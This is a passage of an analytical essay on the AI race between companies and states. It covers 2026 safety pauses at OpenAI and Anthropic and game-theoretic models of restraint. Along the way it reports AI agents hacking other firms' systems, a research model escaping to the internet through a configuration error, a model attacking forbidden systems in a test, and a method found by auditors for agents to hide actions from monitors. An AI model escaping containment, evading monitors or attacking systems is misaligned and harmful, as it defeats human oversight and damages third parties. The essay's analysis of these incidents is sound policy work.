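| OpenAI, 7 August | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from announcement to launch | Launched on 3 September |
| Anthropic, after the summer's incidents | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, after the summer's incidents | Training on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
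| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in any research where they could run code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately. On 18 August it said much of the work involving Astra was still waiting for stronger protections. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

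OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for this. The company also adopted a standing rule for when the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and must otherwise stop the work.

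The delay to Astra was different because it followed from a written rule. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework therefore required stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed its release because of test results, as such frameworks are meant to require.

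The delay was also short. Astra launched less than four weeks later, built on what OpenAI said was its largest training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also reported that Astra behaved better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a test modelled on the July breach. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running lines of research, so the result does not measure what a few extra weeks achieved.

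In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models again. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without its monitors noticing.

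These discoveries make the second pause look worthwhile and the first one too short. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after weeks of work on its defences, and within a month a model had escaped. This does not prove that OpenAI hurried, because some flaws will survive any inspection. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said on 22 October that in a trial review earlier in the year they had also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

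Anthropic told Axios that its summer pauses gave it time to install monitoring that acts immediately and to better isolate its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company had given up more in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers and postponed most new product features. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

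When OpenAI announced its slowdown in mid-August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had suspended some tests and training after the summer's incidents. A rival relying only on public statements would have concluded in mid-August that Anthropic was going at full speed. Restraint that a company reveals only afterwards gives its rivals no reason to slow down in the meantime, so it cannot support the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

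Premise 3 is only that companies take fewer precautions than they would without competition, and these short pauses are compatible with that. They do disprove a cruder version, in which no company will stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days, which is less than 2 per cent of the 51-month delay that a common rule would cause in Gan's worked example. That example rests on assumed figures, and the pauses did not cover all of OpenAI's work.

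The companies may also have chosen how long to pause with their rivals in mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes them as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable and verifiable limits on speed instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed missing.

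### Separating competition from other causes

A company can be careless without fearing its rivals, and it can pause out of self-interest rather than concern for humanity. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Agents that break into other firms' computers hurt such a sale and may lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Even a selfish company with no rivals would have stopped to fix the problem. The pauses that followed the breaches are therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when a danger is serious but nobody outside has noticed it.

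Anthropic's freeze in April is a better test of whether a company will put safety ahead of its position in the race, because it came before the company had disclosed any break-in. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act, since tasks that teach a model to cheat produce a worse product, and its security work protected valuable models from theft. OpenAI's delay to Astra is a better test still because the company acted on a test result, though it did so only weeks after an embarrassment involving its other models. A long delay over a danger that customers could not see and courts would not punish would be much stronger evidence that a company puts safety first.

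It is also unclear why both companies slowed down in the same summer. They may have been waiting for each other, as firms do when danger is high in Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing" equilibrium. But each company had just had accidents of its own, and OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases, so each may have slowed down because of what it found in its own systems.

Besides competition, the most obvious explanation for a company loosening its policy is that it has changed its mind about the danger. Anthropic's policy allows a partial check of this explanation because it lists in separate columns what the company will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the industry column, Anthropic says developers of AI that can automate research should provide a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe,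 and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use one to do so. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and tests of its models' alignment, but does not guarantee the same result.

Anthropic recommends the stricter precautions to everyone, which it would have little reason to do if it had stopped believing in them. It did change its mind about fixed lists of controls for future models, which it now considers too rigid. That explains part of the 2026 revision without reference to rivals. In October 2024 it had also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because, it said, the shorter schedule left too little time for thorough work. That reason is plausible and has nothing to do with competitors, though a critic could call the change a relaxation under pressure.

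Cost is harder to separate from competition, since rivals are one reason a company cannot easily absorb a cost. But a company that only wanted to save money would object to any expensive precaution, while a racing company would object most to losing time and would accept considerable expense to avoid it. Anthropic's commitment to copy a rival's better safeguard is consistent with racing, because it requires effort but not delay. OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring is harder to classify, because giving up computing power both costs money and slows development.

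Games can remove cost and liability. The players in the Paris session of Intelligence Rising had no shareholders or lawyers, and rivalry under the game's rules was enough to make them neglect safety research for a turn. But they also lacked real companies' reasons for caution, such as customers who leave and staff who object, so the game may exaggerate how much rivalry alone would lead companies to neglect safety.

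Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge can be compared with the experiment in which players who fell behind chose unsafe development. Anthropic was the smaller company at the time, with annual revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025 against OpenAI's $24 billion. By May 2026 its revenue had reached $47 billion, while OpenAI's was only about $40 billion in August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Yet Anthropic did not restore the pledge in its July revision, so being behind may not fully explain the withdrawal. However, revenue is a poor measure of who is ahead in capability, and a narrow leader in the 2013 model also has strong reasons to cut corners.

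Companies may also use competition as an excuse. A company that wants to drop an inconvenient promise can always point to its rivals, and an executive's statement that competitors forced the decision does not prove that they did. The companies' policies give outsiders some ways to check. OpenAI has to announce any use of its rival clause, so observers could check whether a competitor had recently made a reckless release. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead. If it is clearly ahead and releases such a model without a strong safety argument, competition will not explain the decision.

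## The objection that someone else will build it anyway

The usual objection to premise 5 (that each racer would do better if all held back) combines three claims: a rival's victory would be worse than one's own, a lead gives a racer time to work on safety, and one racer's restraint changes nothing because the others continue. If others are going to build powerful AI anyway, a developer that holds back gives up its influence and may protect nobody. A company that blames its rivals when it drops a precaution may therefore be right, though it may also be making an excuse. Governments reason about each other in the same way.

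In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer these claims from the standpoint of national self-interest. They count a country as racing only if its main aim in advanced AI is to reach AGI first. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its rivals. A country can spend heavily on AI without racing in this sense.

### Whether a rival's victory would be worse

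Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship does not depend on American values being better. He writes in Situational Awareness that he does not know what the right values are, and that he trusts free societies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could permanently end that process. Even someone with a low opinion of the United States could accept this argument, since voters can remove a bad democratic government.

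Heads of AI companies made similar arguments in 2024. In July, Sam Altman wrote that those with a lead "have a responsibility" to choose a strategy for a more democratic world (quoted in Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*). In October, Amodei proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition (reprinted in The Cairo Review). Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

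The same theme appears in American politics. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements don't make clear which race the speaker means. A government may want its companies to sell the best chips and software without wanting to be first to superintelligence.

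Who wins the race matters only if the winner keeps control of the AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, expect neither the "good guys" nor the "bad guys" to keep it. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent still has reason to care who wins, because the winner would keep control nine times in ten. If the risk is 90 per cent, the winner would keep control only one time in ten, and the case for racing to stop a dictator from winning is much weaker.

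Keeping control of the AI would not make the winner safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe four other ways a catastrophe could happen even if the AI does what its operators want. Someone could seize power at home, or a rival could attack, and Katzke and Futerman describe both of these dangers too. Rapid change could also disrupt one part of society after another until they all collapsed, or competition could lead people to hand over decisions to AI little by little until they no longer had any real influence. A democracy may be better than a dictatorship at preventing a seizure of power, but it has no obvious advantage in preventing the other three.

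Some supporters of the race accept part of this. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls for the "Free World" to win but warns that existential risks would remain for any winner. An American has good reason to prefer a well-controlled American system to a well-controlled Chinese one, but that comparison leaves out most of the ways a race could end.

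### Whether a lead would be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner's second argument is that a leader can pause without losing its lead. He thinks developers may need to delay by, say, six months at the most dangerous stage, when AI is rapidly improving AI, or to move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could take those six months and still be 18 months ahead. He calls this using the lead to "cash in". If the country were only two months ahead, its rival would overtake it two months into the delay.

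The argument becomes stronger if alignment researchers need advanced systems, either to study or to do some of the research. The leader would then have time to study the dangerous system before anyone else had one. Aschenbrenner adds that a leader could impose safety rules on everyone else. He points to the United States, which offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

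All this assumes that a realistic lead is long enough to solve alignment. A two-year lead would be very valuable if alignment took a few more months of work, but nearly useless if it took twenty years. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore suits people who think the problem is hard but close to a solution.

Racing to get ahead also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Suppose that AI has four more levels to pass through before it becomes dangerous, and that a careful developer would spend a year on each. A racer would have two years instead of four. If it arrives with a one-year lead and spends all of it on safety, it has had three years. The racer is still better off if only the last level matters, because it has spent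 18 months there and the careful developer only 12. So the value of a lead depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, which optimists and pessimists about control also disagree about.

Another difficulty is that the leader must be able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to compare the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable system it could handle safely. Tests can show that the first is about to exceed the second, but they help only if the developer then stops. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests. Aschenbrenner's leader has to push for speed for years and then give it up just when the goal seems closest.

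The lead may not last long enough to be useful. Rivals can copy a model's behaviour by training on its answers, and catching up may cost less than pushing forward. They can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say AI companies in 2025 were probably at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. If a decisive advantage requires being far ahead, copying and theft could prevent anyone from getting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might discover better algorithms so quickly that a leader pulled away regardless, but the leader is also most likely to lose control in that case.

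There is little evidence about what real leaders do. OpenAI seemed far ahead when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Aschenbrenner thought Google took about a year and a half to become a serious challenger. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that it never kept the promise. This is one company and one promise, but it is close to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. He knew the case well, having been a member of the team, according to Aalborg University. The university adds that he has since founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

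The American government has not obviously used its lead over China any better. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and that it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Loosening these limits gives up part of the American lead for trade instead of safety.

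Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of work in 2026 despite having close rivals, so a company with a comfortable lead might give up more. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But sharing it did not require the United States to fall behind, whereas Aschenbrenner's leader must let its rivals catch up. A lead makes caution easier for a government or company that already wants to be cautious, but nobody has yet shown that having a lead makes them want to be.

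### Whether restraint changes anything

The third argument is the most persuasive because it can sway people who fear AI and would much prefer that nobody built it. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful". Two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave them permanently behind, so each would expect the other to break the agreement. He notes that climate treaties have had little success with what he regards as a much easier problem.

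Amodei was just as doubtful in January 2026. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies agreed to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing the passage ahead as "both turbulent and inevitable". By September he was calling for slower development. That is compatible with wanting democracies to lead, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that slowing is untenable.

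Many people who worry about safety use the argument to explain why they build AI. Tegmark describes a camp that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own company had better be the one to build it. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause for a similar reason. It thought a careful developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is stronger for a company than for the United States. A company that leaves the race has several close rivals ready to replace it and can't make rules for them. The US government can regulate all American companies at once, which leaves far fewer competitors able to continue.

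Even if some developers hold back, the rest might still build powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. If any one of these projects could succeed, the least cautious would decide the outcome for everyone. But few of them could afford to build a leading system today, and Katzke and Futerman think the first superintelligence project would need the resources of a rich state with its own data centres and chip factories. That would reduce the number of countries whose restraint matters, although cheaper methods could increase it again.

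Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival can lead a sensible government to take a terrible risk. A state is about to be able to build superintelligence and believes it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers that as bad as human extinction, even if the rival keeps control. The state therefore builds, because it believes this halves the chance of the worst outcome.

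The answer can change if the state's restraint affects what its rival does. If holding back reduces the rival's chance of building from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, restraint becomes the safer choice. The two choices are equally dangerous at 10 per cent. But restraint could encourage a rival that sees an opportunity to get ahead. If the rival's chance of building rose to 30 per cent, the case for building would be stronger.

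The example also treats foreign rule as no better than extinction, and not everyone would agree. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that an atomic test would burn the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the opposite view in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead some officials to accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI.

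Let *d* be how bad it would be to live under the rival, as a fraction of how bad it would be to lose control. Suppose the rival also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds. The expected harm of holding back is then

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*),

while the expected harm of building is 0.1. The state should build only if *d* is above about 0.44, that is, if it considers foreign rule at least 44 per cent as bad as losing control.

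If the rival is certain to build, the 0.2 becomes 1. Holding back is then worse for any value of *d* above zero, so even a slight preference for one's own victory is enough to justify building. The claim that AI is "inevitable" therefore matters a great deal, because a government that accepts it needs hardly any other argument for building.

Even then, the calculation assumes that the state is sure to win and that racing does not make it more careless. Suppose that a close race raises the winner's risk of losing control to 30 per cent and that each side wins half the time. The expected harm of racing is then 0.3 + 0.35*d*, against 0.1 + 0.9*d* if the rival builds alone, without hurrying. Racing is better only if *d* is above about 0.36. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the case for racing is much stronger when a rival is certain to build powerful AI, though still not conclusive.

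Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state is ever certain that its rival will race whatever happens, and they do not say what a state should do if it is. A state that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. Holding back removes that reason, and the state can also offer the rival an agreement or threaten it with penalties. How well this works depends on the rival's motives. Restraint can reassure a government that is building out of fear, but it does little to change the plans of one that wants profit or power.

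### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's official AI plans are ambitious, but they differ from what American supporters of the race describe. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Neither plan sets a date for building superintelligence.

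Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance who reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources supported the view that China was racing to AGI. They add other signs that neither superpower was in such a race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published many of their best models for anyone to download. Governments would be unlikely to allow that if they believed the winner would rule the loser.

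The Cairo Review essay describes China's leading developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. It counts about a dozen major companies in each country. If Beijing decided to race, it would probably direct chips and electricity to one or two of them, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which approves AI data centres, has the power to do so. Such a decision would be much better evidence of a race than official statements.

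The evidence that China is racing to build powerful AI first comes mainly from its companies. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Huawei is trying to rebuild the supply chain for advanced chips inside China. Beijing also refused to slow down in September 2026, though that doesn't show it is trying to be first.

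Aschenbrenner would not find China's apparent lack of interest reassuring. He predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up" to AGI, which he expected to happen because of growing AI revenues and the automation of software engineering. China could then build faster than the United States, since in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. More than two years later, Rendall and colleagues still see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. That counts somewhat against his prediction, but a secret programme would be hard to rule out in its early stages.

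Overall, the evidence supports the view that China is competing hard in AI, but gives little support to the idea that its government is racing to superintelligence. This weakens the claim that American restraint would change nothing. The claim is weaker still if, as Aschenbrenner expects, Chinese developers keep up partly by stealing or copying American work, because slower progress in America would then leave them less to copy and slow them too.

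### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could encourage carelessness and conflict even if nobody was racing yet. If an official in Beijing hears American leaders say that the winner will dominate everyone else, he has a reason to prepare for that race, whatever he thought before. American officials can then point to his preparations as proof that they were right.

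*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this charge against Situational Awareness. It calls the work's story of national danger "performative" because telling the story makes the danger more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

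Some of those actors benefit from the story. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, citing sources that include *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. OpenAI, for example, has argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would harm the United States in its race with China. The danger may still be real, since a company can benefit from a true belief, but governments should look for evidence from people who have no financial interest in the matter.

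American chip controls are a better test than speeches because they forced China to respond. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep it from reaching AGI first. Triolo argues in the Cairo Review essay that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and reports that former Google CEO Eric Schmidt now more or less admits that they sped up China's progress. But Jack Clark of Anthropic said in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Both could be right, since the controls may have made China more determined to compete but less able to.

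None of this shows that American talk has caused a Chinese race, particularly if China is not yet racing. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know about the American belief in a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. If so, their response may still depend on what the United States does next. A government that wrongly assumes its rival is racing may start a race that nobody wanted and that would be hard to stop. But it will fall behind if it wrongly assumes its rival is holding back, and whether it can recover depends on how soon it notices.

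## Whether holding back can serve each racer's own interest

Premise 5 is that each racer would do better if all held back. Even if this is true, they may race, because each controls only its own conduct and has to guess at everyone else's. Many people conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Critics of the race reply that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. Joint restraint is better for both sides than a race in either game, but a racer whose rival is holding back has a selfish reason to keep doing the same only in a trust dilemma.

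### The two dilemmas

In these tables, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a state gets by racing alone, which is 12 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman use the trust dilemma's numbers because they think a state racing alone to superintelligence might provoke an attack, lose control of its system or lose its democracy. (Their printed table gives the lone racer 0 and its rival 2, which contradicts their description of the game.)

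A trust dilemma has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. In either, neither state gains by switching alone. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that probability at *t*, it can expect 10*t* from holding back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from racing, so holding back is better if *t* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that B would hold back. Katzke and Futerman think a race would be far worse than joint restraint, and conclude that states could cooperate even if their ways of checking on each other were far from perfect.

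They also suggest that two governments could trust each other once each had shown that it was reliably rational, because neither would then have a reason to cheat. This claim is too strong, because racing is also rational for a government that expects its rival to race. Knowing that a rival is rational is therefore not enough to predict whether it will race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust cannot make holding back the better choice. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Many people still picture the AI race this way. An October 2026 column in The Jakarta Post uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why proposals to pause or ban advanced AI may fail, and adds that China could surge ahead if the United States showed restraint. The column opens with warnings from AI developers that their technology could end humanity. If those warnings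 are right, racing alone brings a large risk along with the prize. That risk may make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, in which case the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

### How great the danger must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, works out how dangerous AI must be for the game to change. Let *W* be the value of winning with the AI under control, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the probability that the winner loses control. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that comes second to a controlled AI loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and the possible loss cancel out. One side's expected payoffs are then:

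| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| Build | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

If the rival holds back, building is worse than holding back when (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* is below 0, which simplifies to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

This is the inequality from the first section with the value of joint restraint set to 0. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk of just over 1 per cent is enough.

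The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and still retaliate if attacked, but a country that chooses not to build superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. By the post's formula, the threshold could be that high only if the harm from a catastrophe were no greater than the benefit of winning.

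Ash's argument is stronger for the case where the rival builds. The term −*pD* then appears in both payoffs and cancels, so building is better by (1 − *p*)*W* however terrible the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this situation, in which a player who waits does not lower the chance of a global disaster, so the disaster's severity has no effect on when players deploy their systems. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a racer only if holding back makes a catastrophe less likely.

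Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty, and each side needs some assurance about the other. How much it needs follows from the payoffs. Holding back is better when the probability that the rival will hold back is above

*t* = (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*).

The table shows the result when *D* is nine times *W*.

| Risk that the winner loses control | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
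|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

At the threshold, a government could hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. At 20 per cent, it could hold back even if it thought its rival was slightly more likely than not to race.

The post points out that making defeat worse never turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody is defeated if nobody builds. But a worse defeat makes trust harder. Suppose that coming second is three times as bad as winning is good, perhaps because the rival is a feared dictatorship. At a risk of 20 per cent, the confidence a racer needs that its rival will hold back rises from 44 to 62 per cent. A government that dreads its rival can still prefer joint restraint, but it will want much better evidence that the rival is also holding back.

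The post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's mistakes count. This assumption makes assurance matter more. The author accepts in the comments that the result changes if a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each side's AI could do so independently, with the same probability *p*. Building in response to a rival then adds a second source of danger, and holding back is best whatever the rival does once *p* is above *W*/*D*. With *D* nine times *W*, that happens at about 11 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent at which mutual restraint becomes stable, so nearly all the need for trust would disappear. The Hugging Face breach showed that present systems can do harm before anybody has won the race. Whether a loser's superintelligence could do harm is less clear, since a winner that kept control might be able to stop it.

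### What changes if AGI is certain to arrive

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model a race between two countries in which somebody is certain to build AGI, and holding back means developing it carefully. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control.

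The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger than the left-hand side. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 20. If both are careful, each can expect 60. With *c* at 10 a lone accelerator gets 70, so each is tempted to cheat, but with *c* at 30 it gets only 50. Although the report's title mentions only a prisoner's dilemma, its model allows for both games.

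Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in either case, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the full harm anyway, and its own acceleration adds nothing to that harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If the second country to accelerate increased the harm by more than 20 in this example, that country would do better to stay careful, and mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium.

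AGI takes years to develop, and a country can change course along the way. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their model over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, which ends the game, and until then each country earns an interim return from its AI. Suppose that both countries promise to stay careful, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. (Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.) In the simplest case, where interim returns are the same at either pace, the threat is enough to keep both countries careful if

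*c* > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

where *h* is the probability that AGI arrives in a given round.

With *c* at 10 and a gain of 20 from cheating, racers who decide only once face a prisoner's dilemma, but racers who decide repeatedly can sustain restraint as long as *h* is below 50 per cent. A racer that cheats by accelerating for one round benefits only if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival responds, and both bear the full cost of racing. If *h* is 80 per cent, however, cheating is worth 16 and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. Restraint that depends on this threat is therefore likely to break down when AGI seems close, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous.

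The threat would also fail in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma if both sides knew which round would be the last. Nobody could punish cheating in the last round, so both would cheat. Because they would cheat in the last round anyway, threatening to do so could not deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help sustain restraint.

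Countries have another reason to be patient if, before AGI arrives, careful development earns them more than a mutual rush would, perhaps because customers want reliable products. This matters most while AGI seems far off. But a country that can earn a lot by accelerating alone has more reason to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh find a different limit for two equally capable firms. In their pacing equilibrium, both firms pause while their capabilities are not too far above the safety threshold, but race once they are far above it. In their model, each further advance above the threshold adds no more risk than the last, and may add less, so a firm already far above it may have little to lose by continuing. Both models suggest that restraint is easier to establish early.

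*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, includes sabotage in its model of competition between the United States and China. The model begins as a prisoner's dilemma in which both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the chance of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the competition worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can help. Cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root adds existential risks that build up over time, including misuse and misalignment. Abraham and colleagues describe a similar way out of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a shared danger outweighs the gain from racing.

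Some strategists hope that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks AI dominance, a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In terms of the two tables at the start of this section, the threat would lower the payoff for racing alone and might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

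### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, makes the fullest formal case that holding back can serve a racer's own interest. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be built safely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but it gives its formulas in full for readers to check.

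Two states each choose once whether to race or to pause, and five quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
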